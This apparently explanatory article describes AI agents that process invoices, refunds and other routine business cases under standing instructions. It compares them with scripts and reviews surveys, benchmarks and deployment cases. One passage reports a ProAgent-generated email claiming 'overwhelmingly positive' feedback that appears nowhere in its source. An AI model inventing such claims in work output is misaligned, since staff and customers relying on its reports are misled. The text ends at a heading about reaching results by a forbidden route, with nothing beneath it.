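# AI agents that carry out standing instructions in routine business processes, and how they are overseen

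## Scripts, chat models and agents acting on standing instructions

A language model is a system trained to continue text. Most people know it as a chat model, where someone types a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. The model can also request actions in other software, such as a database query, an email or a payment order. Each function it can call this way is a tool. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action until the job ends.

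Companies now use agents for work that recurs thousands of times in much the same form, such as paying invoices, granting refunds and answering support tickets. They give the agents standing instructions, which apply to every later case without a new request from a person. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own process. A case is one item passing through the process, and a run is one attempt by the agent to handle a case from start to finish.

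Take an invented firm that receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month (this and every other figure about the firm is illustrative). Each invoice goes through six steps:

1. Read the document: supplier, invoice number, amounts, order number.
2. Find the purchase order, the firm's own record of what it ordered and at what price.
3. Compare the invoice with the order.
4. Assign a ledger code, the number under which the accounts group this kind of spending.
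5. Post the invoice, that is, enter it in the accounts as money owed.
6. Schedule the payment.

One of the 10,000 invoices comes from a supplier of cardboard boxes. The total is 4,180 euros: 4,000 for the boxes, which matches the order, and 180 for a "pallet charge" that the order does not list. The supplier has also redesigned its invoice, and the order number now appears only in the covering email.

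### Four ways to handle one invoice

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that repeats scripted clicks and keystrokes by fixed rules, without a language model. The firm's script opens each attachment, copies whatever is in the top right corner, pastes it into the search field of the accounting program and compares the two totals. On the box supplier's new layout, the top right corner contains a telephone number, so the search finds no order. If the developer wrote a rule for failed searches, the script sends the invoice to a clerk's queue; otherwise it halts. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026), which compares a script and an agent on a laboratory's web portal, describes RPA as deterministic (the same input leads to the same steps) but sensitive to changes in the interface.

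The clerk who picks the invoice out of the queue may paste it and the order into a chat model and ask whether a pallet charge counts as a delivery cost. The model returns text, which may be right or wrong, and nothing happens in the accounts until she acts on it. Weber (2026) writes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that a large language model (LLM) "cannot act; it can only produce text." The clerk still has to find the order, post the invoice and pay it.

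In a fixed workflow, ordinary software called a workflow engine runs the steps in a set order, and the language model does one of them. Here the model's only job is to read the email and the attachment and return the supplier, the amounts and the order number as labelled fields. It will probably find the order number in the email, which the script could not do. Hand-written rules then look up the order, find a difference of 180 euros between the two totals and send the case to a clerk. Escalation means handing a case to a person because a rule or a confidence score calls for it.

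*From Chaos to Automation* (2025) describes a reading step of this kind that combines a language model with simpler pattern-matching for RPA. The system scored 0.99 on résumés but only 0.81 on invoices on the Jaccard index, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, probably because the two kinds of document differ so much. These scores are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but they show why the rules around the model matter, because a comparison that a programmer wrote can still catch a total that the model misread.

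An agent receives the same invoice together with the standing instructions and a set of tools, but no fixed sequence. If the document lacks an order number, the agent can open the email; if the email has none either, it can search for open orders from that supplier. The model's output at each step determines whether it takes these actions and in what order. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, makes the same distinction between workflows, which follow code paths that a developer laid down, and agents, in which the model directs the process and its own use of tools. The two can also be combined, for example when a workflow engine holds the six steps and starts an agent inside just one of them.

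### One run of the loop

Suppose the firm's standing instructions include matching every invoice to a purchase order, accepting delivery charges of up to 200 euros that the order does not list, and sending any other difference to the accounts staff.

A run starts with a trigger, either a scheduled time or an event in another system. Here the trigger is the arrival of the supplier's email. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a supply-chain agent that starts when stock falls below a threshold, reorders, and records the purchase order in the company's business software, without anyone opening a conversation.

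The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, then assembles a prompt. Weber divides the material in a prompt into general instructions, the current circumstances and the task. The standing instructions are general instructions, the case data (here, the text of the invoice) supply the circumstances, and the task is to process the invoice. The prompt must also describe each tool, including when it applies and how to call it.

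The model's first output is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its parameters, in this case a request to open the covering email. The harness recognises the request, and the harness, rather than the model, runs the function, using credentials it holds on the model's behalf. It then adds the text of the email to the prompt and calls the model again. The second output requests the purchase order by number, and the result shows boxes for 4,000 euros.

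The next step is the only one that calls for judgement, because the instructions do not mention pallets. If the model's output treats the pallet charge as a delivery charge, the next tool call posts 4,180 euros, with 4,000 under packaging and 180 under freight. Otherwise, the next call hands the case to the accounts staff and the run ends. After a posting, the accounting program returns a confirmation number, and the model requests a payment on the due date. The harness either executes that request or holds it at an approval gate, where the process stops until a person accepts or rejects the proposed action. After the last result, the model produces a closing message without a tool call, and the harness ends the run.

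That makes five calls to the model. Another invoice might take three, or thirty. According to Weber, workflows make a fixed number of calls, while loops of this kind have no set number. Developers therefore often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, as Anthropic notes. They also have to plan for runs that stop partway through. If the connection fails just after the payment request, a plain retry could pay the supplier twice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* therefore recommends an identifying key on every action that writes to an outside system, so that a repeated request has no further effect.

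*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it runs a cycle of planning, acting, observing and repeating. Chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation also have such loops, as the report acknowledges; the general-purpose model inside the loop is new. The report also warns that words such as "plan" describe patterns in a system's output and do not imply human-like understanding; the same applies to "choose".

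### What standing instructions change

With a chat model, a person starts every exchange and decides whether to act on the answer. An agent on standing instructions can start work and act without a person. For example, the agent began handling the box supplier's invoice when an email arrived, without anyone asking it to. According to Weber, users can step in at each answer from a chat model, at optional checkpoints in a workflow, and only at the final result from a coding agent, which runs the kind of loop described above. Workflows with model steps also tend to start from events or schedules and run with nobody watching. The extra difficulty with agents is that they run unattended and also have an open choice of steps.

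When a chat model gets the pallet question wrong, it produces a sentence that the clerk may notice is wrong, whereas an agent's mistake produces a ledger entry and a payment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agent products, similarly distinguishes between chatbots, which often cause harm through users who act on what they read, and agents, which can cause it directly. The wrong payment may also be a silent error, one that raises no error message and looks like a normal result.

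A single phrase in standing instructions can apply to many cases. If 3 per cent of the firm's invoices carry a pallet charge of 180 euros, the words "delivery charges" affect 300 invoices and 54,000 euros in pallet charges a month, though whoever wrote them was probably not thinking of pallets. A clerk with a chat model decides whether a pallet charge counts as a delivery charge for one invoice at a time. Standing instructions can also make mistakes easier to fix, since one added sentence about pallets can correct every later case if the model applies it.

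Unlike a script, an agent can cope with input for which nobody wrote a rule, such as the order number that moved to the email. UiPath's *About agents* recommends agents for unstructured work full of exceptions and scripts for repetitive, structured work. This advice comes from a company that sells both RPA and agents, and the page gives no test results, but it fits the box invoice well enough.

An agent's behaviour is harder to predict from its code than an RPA script's. An auditor can read the script and work out what it will do with a given invoice. The agent's code only calls the model, runs the tool named in the output, adds the result to the model's input and repeats. Neither this code nor the plain-language standing instructions determine the answer to the pallet question. That depends on the model's numerical parameters, which nobody can read like a rulebook. The auditor can still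 establish the outer limits of what the agent can do. For example, it cannot change a supplier's bank details if none of its tools can.

UiPath calls agents probabilistic and scripts deterministic, and an agent may indeed handle the same invoice differently on two runs. The probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, written pass^k, can therefore be well below its success rate on a single attempt. Even if a model always gave the same output for the same invoice, an auditor would still have to guess how it would handle an unfamiliar one, so the firm has to run cases and check the results.

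### From RPA to "agentic process automation"

*Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) traces the automation of office work through several waves. Early on, organisations used standard operating procedures (SOPs), which are written steps and rules for a recurring task, along with checklists and forms to organise work that people still did themselves. Later systems took decision rules out of individual applications and made routine decisions automatically, and robotic process automation (RPA) imitated how a person uses a program's screens.

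Ye, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *ProAgent*, proposed "agentic process automation" as the next step after RPA. They argued that RPA is limited because people have to design every workflow, and because a workflow cannot make decisions that its designer was unable to reduce to rules. Their system used a language model, GPT-4, both to build workflows and to make such decisions. It turned a plain-language request into a workflow written as program code, and inserted one of two components where rules were not enough. A "DataAgent" carried out a task described in words, such as writing a report. A "ControlAgent" read the data and chose among branches already in the workflow.

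Ye and colleagues tried it on a single example in n8n, an open-source workflow platform. In the example, a manager wants a short chat message about each business line that serves consumers, and an emailed analysis with suggestions about each line that serves other businesses. The system built a workflow of seven nodes, and they show two business lines going down the correct branches. So the idea was feasible, but two successes are too few to estimate an error rate, and they did not compare the workflow with one built by hand. The generated email also included a claim of "overwhelmingly positive" feedback on a product, although the product description printed in the paper contains no mention of feedback.

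ProAgent was closer to a fixed workflow than to the free-running agent in the invoice example, because its ControlAgent could only choose from ready-made branches. Schulz and colleagues have since used the term "agent process automation" more broadly, for an agent that operates a web browser. Ye and colleagues also warned of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequately checking it. They feared that staff who were used to stable, rule-based workflows would wrongly assume that agents were just as reliable.

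### A word without an agreed meaning

Staufer and colleagues call the definitions of "agent" nebulous and decline to add another. Weber minimally defines an agent as any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. The clerk's chat model would qualify under this definition. Anthropic calls both workflows and agents "agentic systems" but reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs the process. An OECD.AI post, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, requires an agent to pursue goals with a degree of autonomy and generally uses "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents.

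Vendors use the word "agent" even more loosely in product names. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues documented, 13 are enterprise platforms, typically workflow builders with agentic actions at individual steps. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, complained of "agent washing", the rebranding of assistants, chatbots and RPA as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agent vendors were real. That estimate deserves little weight because it came in a press release that does not explain the count. Gartner (2026) repeated the complaint about software for supply-chain planning.

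Weber's account is more favorable to the vendors. Across 22 systems, the change of label from "copilot" to "agent" coincided with a real change in design, from single steps that the user confirms to multi-step plans where the user sees only the outcome. However, the set is illustrative, and Weber relied mainly on vendors' own documentation for the commercial systems. Both accounts may well be right, since Weber's commercial examples come largely from large, established suppliers such as Microsoft, SAP and Siemens, while Gartner was describing thousands of vendors.

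A firm can buy any of the four arrangements under the name "agent". The buyer would learn more from a trial with the box supplier's invoice than from the label. The log would show whether the run began without a person's request and whether anyone had decided in advance what should happen after a failed search.

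## Which business processes are given to agents, and with what results

Companies have tried agents on many kinds of office work that arrive as a stream of similar cases. The table lists seven kinds, with what an agent would typically read, what it could change and what a mistake might lead to. Reconciliation means matching the firm's own books against bank and supplier statements. Many deployers let an agent change less than the third column suggests.

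| Process | What the agent reads | What it could change | What a mistake might cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service and refunds | Messages, order history, refund policy | Replies, refunds, account details | An unjustified refund, or a customer wrongly turned away |
| Invoices and reconciliation | Invoices, purchase orders, bank statements | Ledger entries, payment orders | Overpayment, or the same bill paid twice |
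| Insurance claims and approvals | Claim forms, medical or repair records, policy terms | The status of a claim, the sum offered | A loss for the insurer, or a patient who waits for treatment |
| Identity checks on new customers | Passports, company registers, sanctions lists | A risk rating, the opening of an account | An account for a fraudster, or none for an honest customer |
| Procurement | Stock levels, quotations, contracts | Orders, supplier records | Goods nobody needs, or a production line without parts |
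| Personnel administration | Employee records, leave requests, employment rules | Leave balances, pay data, letters | Wrong pay, or private data in the wrong hands |
| IT tickets | Error reports, system logs, access rights | Passwords, permissions, server settings | An outage, or a way in for an intruder |

The harm a mistake does depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. An accountant can move the box supplier's pallet charge to another ledger code at the end of the month, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a sample of 998,481 tool calls by the company's models. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. The share may well be higher in the processes above, since nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore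 an earlier version.

Some mistakes also take much longer to surface than errors in new code, which a programmer can test within minutes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent used in insurance whose developers get feedback only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

### What the deployed agents do

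First-hand accounts are scarce because companies usually don't disclose how their agents work. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 development teams on condition of anonymity. Fourteen had a system in production and six had a pilot with real users. The teams that built the systems reported the results themselves, and no outsider audited them.

Clinicians use the insurance AI agent when they need an insurer's approval for a treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent completes each step on its own, but the developers fixed the goals and the order of the steps.

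In IT support, one team's agent sorts incidents and writes bug reports for engineers but cannot modify the live systems. Another team's agent recommends a repair, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out.

One company's agent for personnel administration replaced a mix of staff work and older software. Its developers found it hard to measure the improvement because they had no single earlier system to compare it with.

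The customer-service cases include an agent that helps sales staff with customer care and two voice agents. Slow responses are the main technical problem for the voice agents. Even customer-facing systems typically support a human expert who checks the output. Some deployers also limit the agent to certain kinds of request. Klarna's customer-service assistant, described below, is a more ambitious example.

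Independent first-hand accounts are harder to find for invoices, identity checks and procurement, but usage data show that companies are attempting related work. Anthropic (2026) reported in its January Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its models, that office and administrative tasks made up 13 per cent of traffic through its API in November 2025, up 3 percentage points since August. The API is the interface through which other companies' software calls the models. Anthropic took the increase as a sign that businesses were automating routine work such as email, document processing and scheduling. Its March report (Anthropic, 2026) also described automated support for billing and payment problems as common in this traffic. These findings do not show how often the work was correct.

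Developers interviewed by Pan and colleagues said that agents taking minutes per task were still ten times as fast as people. This speed matters most where staff are short, but it does not show that the results are correct. Fifteen of the 20 systems can work in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches. In the researchers' wider survey, only 39 per cent of respondents with deployed systems had compared their agent with older software or human work. Of those who had considered an alternative, 83 per cent preferred the agent. That figure probably overstates the preference for agents, because a team that chose a script instead would have had no deployed agent to report on.

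Sixteen of the 20 systems follow a structured workflow. *Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a five-level maturity scale for industry agents. The lowest level, a "process execution system", needs only short-lived memory and a fixed linear plan. Many of the systems in production seem to belong near the bottom of this scale. They are more like the firm's fixed invoice workflow than like an agent that chooses all its own steps.

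### A script and an agent on the same three tasks

Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, compared robotic process automation (RPA) with an AI agent. They built scripts in UiPath's RPA software and gave the same jobs to Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 4. The agent works through the screen as a person would, receiving screenshots and returning mouse clicks and keystrokes.

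The tasks came from a public website of RPA exercises:

- Data entry: copy employee records from a spreadsheet into a web form whose fields change position after every round.
- Monitoring: watch a fictional share price and report when it falls below 70 dollars.
- Document extraction: open four invoices in two different layouts, read the number, date, company and total from each image, and save them to a file together with the due date and an identifier from the web page.

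The researchers planned ten runs of each task with each technology. They ran the agent only once on data entry because the application froze after several actions and lost the context when they refreshed it. They had already cut the invoice task from several pages to one to accommodate the agent.

| Task | Script: average time | Script: successes | Agent: average time | Agent: successes | Time to build script | Time to write prompt |
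|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 139.8 s | 10 of 10 | – | 0 of 1 | about 40 min | – |
| Monitoring | 53.9 s | 10 of 10 | 109.8 s | 9 of 10 | about 38 min | about 10 min |
| Document extraction | 20 s | 10 of 10 | 202.8 s | 6 of 10 | about 240 min | about 15 min |

The script was about twice as fast at monitoring and ten times as fast with the invoices, and both differences were statistically significant. The evidence on reliability is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. For the invoice task, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gave a p-value of 0.087, meaning that if the two technologies were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would appear in about 9 of 100 such experiments. The script succeeded in all ten runs, but this does not establish that it is flawless, since a script that fails a quarter of the time would do the same in about 1 of 18 sets of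 ten runs.

The build times come from one developer, measured once per task. Průcha and colleagues report that, for the invoice script, the developer spent an hour studying documentation and another hour correcting the output format. Even if a more experienced developer had written the script in only two hours, writing the prompt would still have been eight times as fast.

The agent read tables and invoices accurately and found the right form fields after they moved. It failed mainly because the application froze or because it took steps the task did not need, such as opening an office program. These results support having the model read the document and ordinary software carry out the steps, as in the fixed workflow for the box supplier's invoice. Průcha and colleagues did not test such a hybrid but recommend it for further research.

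Their agent was also at a disadvantage because it had to click through web pages, looking at the screen repeatedly. The firm's invoice agent needs far fewer steps because it calls tools that return the purchase order directly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about agents that operate a screen than about agents in general.

Newer models would probably change part of the result. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and Anthropic did not recommend the beta software around it for production use. Anthropic has since cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) described its models as able to work autonomously for hours. A breakdown after a few form fields would now be surprising, and six successes out of ten is a poor guide to current models.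 But nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three tasks with a 2026 model, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The difference in speed is more likely to persist, because the agent has to call a model between actions and the script does not. A newer model also does not always improve a working process. One team told Pan and colleagues that it had to keep an old model running alongside a new one because its prompts and tests depended on the old model's behaviour.

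### When a script is still the better choice

Whether a script is worth writing depends largely on volume. One run of the invoice task cost about 0.28 dollars in model fees, or 7 cents for each of the four invoices. Writing the prompt instead of the script saved 225 minutes. At an illustrative developer rate of 60 dollars an hour, that time is worth 225 dollars, which the model fees would exceed after about 800 runs, or 3,200 invoices. The invented firm, with its 10,000 invoices a month, would reach that point in about ten days. For a job that runs twice a week, the agent would stay cheaper for years. Průcha and colleagues also think agents are best suited to small automations that run infrequently.

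This calculation leaves out the licence for the RPA software, repairs to the script and, most importantly, failed runs. The firm would need 2,500 runs a month. If 40 per cent failed, as in the experiment, the clerks would have to deal with 1,000 failed runs covering 4,000 invoices, and their wages for this work would far exceed the 700 dollars in model fees. If the failure rate were much lower, the fees and the few unnoticed errors would both matter more.

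A script can cope with a changing layout if the changes are foreseen. The form in the data-entry task changed every round, and UiPath's software still succeeded ten times out of ten because the developer knew about the changes in advance. Scripts have trouble with changes that nobody foresaw, like the box supplier's new invoice. Průcha and colleagues measured how long a script takes to build but not how long it takes to repair after an unforeseen change, and an agent might save the most time on those repairs.

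The firm can use both scripts and agents. Suppose 30 large suppliers send 8,000 of its invoices in stable layouts, and several hundred small suppliers send the other 2,000. Scripts can handle the 30 layouts quickly and cheaply, and an agent can handle the rest. If the script's search fails because the box supplier has redesigned its invoice, the firm can send that supplier's invoices to the agent until a developer updates the script.

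### How many companies use agents

The most recent large survey is *The state of AI in 2026*, from the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). It defines agents as AI systems, built on foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models), that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above 1 billion dollars, 40 per cent said that their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. In the survey, "scaling" comes after experimenting and piloting.

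These are shares of respondents rather than of companies, and an organisation counts even if it scales agents in only one department. The shares for individual functions are much lower. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade article on the survey, 12 per cent of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11 per cent in knowledge management and 10 per cent in software engineering. Manufacturing had the lowest share, at 3 per cent, so the shares for personnel, customer-service operations and supply chains are between 3 and 10 per cent. Agents are still uncommon in any given process, although many large companies now use them somewhere.

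Adoption has grown, but the share of respondents who attribute at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI is about 37 per cent, as it was in 2025. The question covered all uses of AI, including chatbots and programming tools, so the answers do not show how much agents contribute. Respondents often reported lower costs within particular functions, most commonly supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing. These savings may be too small to affect a whole company's accounts, or the company may spend them elsewhere.

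Pan and colleagues studied a smaller and less representative group in more detail, recruited mostly through conferences, an online course and professional networks. They received 306 survey responses and analysed the 86 that concerned systems in production or pilot use. They counted a system as an agent only if it combined a foundation model with tools, memory and reasoning to carry out tasks of several steps. Fewer than 86 people answered each question. Eighty per cent of respondents wanted higher productivity and 72 per cent wanted to save staff hours, while only 12 per cent cited lower risk. Sixty-eight per cent of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The main users were employees of the same organisation in 52 per cent of cases and outside customers in 40 per cent. Few of these systems seem to run without human oversight, although people who worry about control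 may be more likely to answer such a survey.

Anthropic can observe use directly, but only of its own models. In September 2025, it classified 77 per cent of business use through its API as automated, compared with about 50 per cent on its chat website. Its reports count use as automated when the model completes a task with little or no input from the user. That includes a request to translate one document, so the figure does not measure agents on standing instructions. The figure is also out of date, because Anthropic found that the automated share of API traffic had "decreased sharply" by February 2026. One possible reason is the growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which accounts for a large part of the sampled traffic and often involves a programmer in the work.

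In the sample of tool calls from early 2026, back-office automation made up 9.1 per cent of calls and finance and accounting 4.0 per cent, according to a summary on the blog of Cosmic, a software vendor. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 per cent of all calls. A model classified the calls and had no access to any review that took place later in a customer's own systems. The shares are also only a rough measure of how much agent work concerns business processes, because jobs that require more calls carry more weight. An agent that pays an invoice in five steps counts for less than one that edits a program in fifty.

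### When companies bring people back

An agent can disappoint a firm by handling cases badly, or by handling them well without saving as much as the firm expected. Suppose an agent gets 9,700 of 10,000 invoices right, but nobody can tell which 300 are wrong. If the firm keeps all its clerks to check every invoice, the agent has saved little or nothing. Conversely, a firm that has halved its accounts staff may consider its agent a success until it adds up the overpayments from pallet charges the agent wrongly accepted.

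Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. The assistant handled refunds and returns as well as questions. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant, which presumably still handled many simple requests well enough. Klarna itself reported both the success and the later problem, and gave no error rate for either that an outsider could check. Quality may have suffered because the assistant gave poor answers, or because Klarna had left too few people for the cases it could not resolve.

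Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot for incoming calls. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that staff were working overtime to answer them. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised and conceded that it had not properly considered all the relevant business factors when it declared the jobs redundant. Its business case was wrong at least about how much work would remain. The dispute did not settle whether the bot answered callers correctly. It is also unclear whether the bot was an agent in the sense used here or a simpler system that sorted calls.

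Expectations of job cuts extend beyond these two companies. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. In the 2026 survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that only 14 per cent reported such a decline. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern. Slow projects, new work for existing staff and agents that needed more checking than planned could all have contributed to this gap, but the survey cannot separate their effects. Even so, the share expecting a decline over the coming year has risen to 39 per cent.

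## How written procedures guide an agent, and where they fall short

Most accounts departments have a written procedure for supplier invoices, which is the obvious starting point for an agent's standing instructions. But they wrote it for clerks, who can ask a colleague and can remember last month's invoices. An agent has only the text and data that the software around it supplies.

### From the staff manual to the prompt

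A language model has no memory of earlier runs unless the harness stores one for it. The harness therefore sends the model the standing instructions again with every invoice, 10,000 times a month at the fictional firm. The simplest method is to include the whole procedure, with a few sentences about the agent's role and the format of its answers.

Procedures often refer to other documents, such as a purchasing policy, which may be too long to include in every prompt. Many systems retrieve passages from them instead. The software cuts the documents into pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each case, it adds the pieces whose numbers are closest to the current request's numbers to the prompt.

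Tool descriptions are instructions too, although accountants rarely see them. If a programmer described one field of the posting tool as "freight and other supplier surcharges", the model may enter the pallet charge there and treat it as a delivery charge, even if the author of the procedure intended something else. Stored examples can have a similar effect. If the prompt contains one old invoice on which a clerk accepted a fuel surcharge of 150 euros, the model may accept other kinds of surcharges too.

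The accounts department, the purchasing department and a programmer may each own part of this material without ever reading the rest.

### How instructions fail on an invoice

The pallet charge showed that "delivery charges" is ambiguous. The 200-euro limit is ambiguous too, because it could apply to each invoice or to each order. If the box supplier splits one order into three deliveries and adds 180 euros to each invoice, the agent could accept 540 euros in total without breaking the rule as written.

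The clerks may also know that this supplier refunds its pallet charges when the firm returns the pallets, so they book the 180 euros as a deposit and claim it back later. Nobody wrote this down because everyone in the office knew it, so the agent books the money as freight and the firm never claims it. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of such missing knowledge. A Texas health centre's procedure for registering patients includes two separate steps for verifying insurance, with no explanation of how to do it or why it happens twice, though experienced staff presumably know.

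Rules conflict most easily when different departments write them. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an invoice-matching agent at an imaginary company. The company's operating procedure accepts price differences below 250 euros from preferred suppliers, while its procurement policy sends every difference on medical equipment to compliance staff. If a preferred supplier overcharges by 90 euros for a medical device, the two rules call for different actions. A clerk would probably ask somebody which rule to follow, but unless the agent's instructions rank the two, its action may depend on which one the retrieval software happened to find.

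Some invoices aren't covered by any rule. Suppose a Swiss supplier bills 4,000 francs for an order of 4,000 euros, and the procedure was written when the firm bought only within the euro area. The model might convert the amount, hand the case to a clerk, or ignore the currencies and find that the numbers match. A general instruction to escalate anything unusual helps only if the model recognises the case as unusual.

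Rules also go out of date. If the finance director lowers the limit for delivery charges from 200 to 100 euros and emails the staff, the clerks can apply the new limit the next morning, but the agent will keep accepting a 180-euro charge until somebody edits its prompt. If the agent uses retrieval to look up a policy, it may get either the old version or the new one, because the two resemble each other.

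Finally, an agent can miss a sound and current rule in a long text. The model may fail to apply a rule on page 31 of the manual, or the retrieval software may never supply that page. Kirchdorfer and colleagues observed this retrieval failure when an employee asked for notebooks without naming a cost centre, the code for the department that pays. The company's finance policy required one for every purchase, but that passage had little in common with a request for notebooks. The software did not retrieve it, and the agent created the purchase request.

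### Misreading a rule and following a bad one

An agent can make a firm overpay by misapplying a sound rule or by correctly applying an obsolete one, and the two errors need different fixes. Suppose the written procedure lets the agent accept delivery charges of up to 200 euros. If it accepts a charge of 230 euros, it has misapplied the rule, and a stronger model may avoid that mistake. But if the finance director lowered the limit to 100 euros a week ago and nobody updated the procedure, the agent will accept a charge of 180 euros because the text still allows it. A stronger model would probably apply the old limit even more reliably, so somebody has to change the text.

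An investigator can tell the two apart by asking whether a careful newcomer with exactly the same text would have done the same. The test requires a record of what the model received on that run, including any retrieved passages. The pallet charge is a harder case because two careful newcomers might disagree about it.

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, found an ordering mistake in a customer-service procedure. The conditions for escalating a case came before the conditions for marking it resolved, so the model escalated cases without checking whether they were already resolved. In pilot runs, agents that received the procedure one step at a time scored 14 percentage points lower than agents that could read all of it. After the order was corrected, the difference fell to 4 points. The agents that could read the whole procedure had apparently worked around part of the mistake.

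### SOP-Bench

Nandi and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, built SOP-Bench to measure how well agents carry out standard operating procedures (SOPs). Experts drafted the procedures from real industrial practice. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, then made the wording consistent and generated the test data, the tools and their code, all of which the experts checked. The experts and the model also added complications such as redundant details, ambiguous conditions and tools that no task needs. The benchmark contains 13 procedures in 12 business domains, with 2,411 tasks. Its tools return stored results, which makes runs comparable but leaves out the failures that agents would encounter in live systems.

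The researchers tested 11 models in two kinds of agent. A function-calling agent requests tools directly, for up to 10 rounds, while a ReAct agent writes out its reasoning between tool calls, for up to 15. Only Claude models ran in the function-calling agent. A task counts as a success if the final output matches the expected answer.

The table shows seven of the procedures. Three experts rated how hard each one is to understand, how ambiguous it is and how much reasoning it needs. The second column gives the average of their ratings.

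| Procedure | Experts' difficulty rating (1–10) | Average success | Best success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral abuse, simple version | 6.3 | 94% | 98% |
| Sorting sellers' emails | 5.3 | 89% | 99% |
| Patient registration | 4.3 | 88% | 100% |
| Referral abuse, complex version | 8.7 | 84% | 98% |
| Warehouse package inspection | 4.7 | 44% | 69% |
| Content flagging | 7.7 | 38% | 60% |
| Video annotation | 9.7 | 28% | 58% |

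The best score on a procedure for checking the identity of business customers was also about 58 per cent, the lowest best score for any procedure. Across all procedures, Claude 4 Opus in the ReAct agent scored highest, at 72 per cent, and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored lowest, at 48. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached only 63 per cent in the same agent, so a firm that changes models should test its instructions again. All 11 models are old by late 2026, and current ones would probably score higher.

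Extra tools also lowered the scores. On video annotation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 37 per cent of tasks with only the six tools it needed, and in 21 per cent when the researchers added 20 others.

How much ambiguity harms agents' performance is less clear. Nandi and colleagues did not run the same procedure with and without its ambiguous passages, and the experts' ratings mix ambiguity with other kinds of difficulty. The ratings also predict performance poorly, since agents did well on the complex version of referral abuse and badly on the apparently easy warehouse inspection. The warehouse result is probably partly an artefact of a faulty barcode tool. Schabert and Peters found that the tool in the public version gives a wrong answer in 41 per cent of cases to any agent that follows the procedure faithfully.

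### SOP-Maze

*SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on procedures that a company was already giving to such models. Its 397 tasks are built from the 23 most common scenarios in 300,000 records of internal use at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and booking platform. In each task, the model reads a procedure, which averages about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and an input such as a customer conversation. It then has to return the right decision with no tools available.

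A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2, and anything else earns nothing. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking, scored 46 out of 100, which means it got about a third of the tasks fully correct. The researchers chose inputs that reflected problems users had reported, so these scores do not estimate the error rate in Meituan's daily business. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the version published in July 2026, divides the tasks into 3,422 subtasks and still reports that nearly all leading models struggle.

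The most common error was "route blindness", in which models took the wrong branch or skipped steps. Their written reasoning showed that they often misread the context, concluded that a condition had already been met, and moved on too early. They also tended to apply a general rule instead of a specific one, even when the procedure gave the specific rule priority. Conversations caused other errors. For example, when a customer threatened to complain but ended with "I'll let it slide this time", models still recorded a complaint.

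Wang and colleagues found that real procedures grow piece by piece and sometimes contradict themselves. They resolved these contradictions with the users, because a benchmark needs one correct answer per task. The experts behind SOP-Bench also checked that each test case had an unambiguous answer. Neither benchmark therefore tests what an agent does when two rules conflict, as with the overpriced medical device.

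### The right result by a forbidden route

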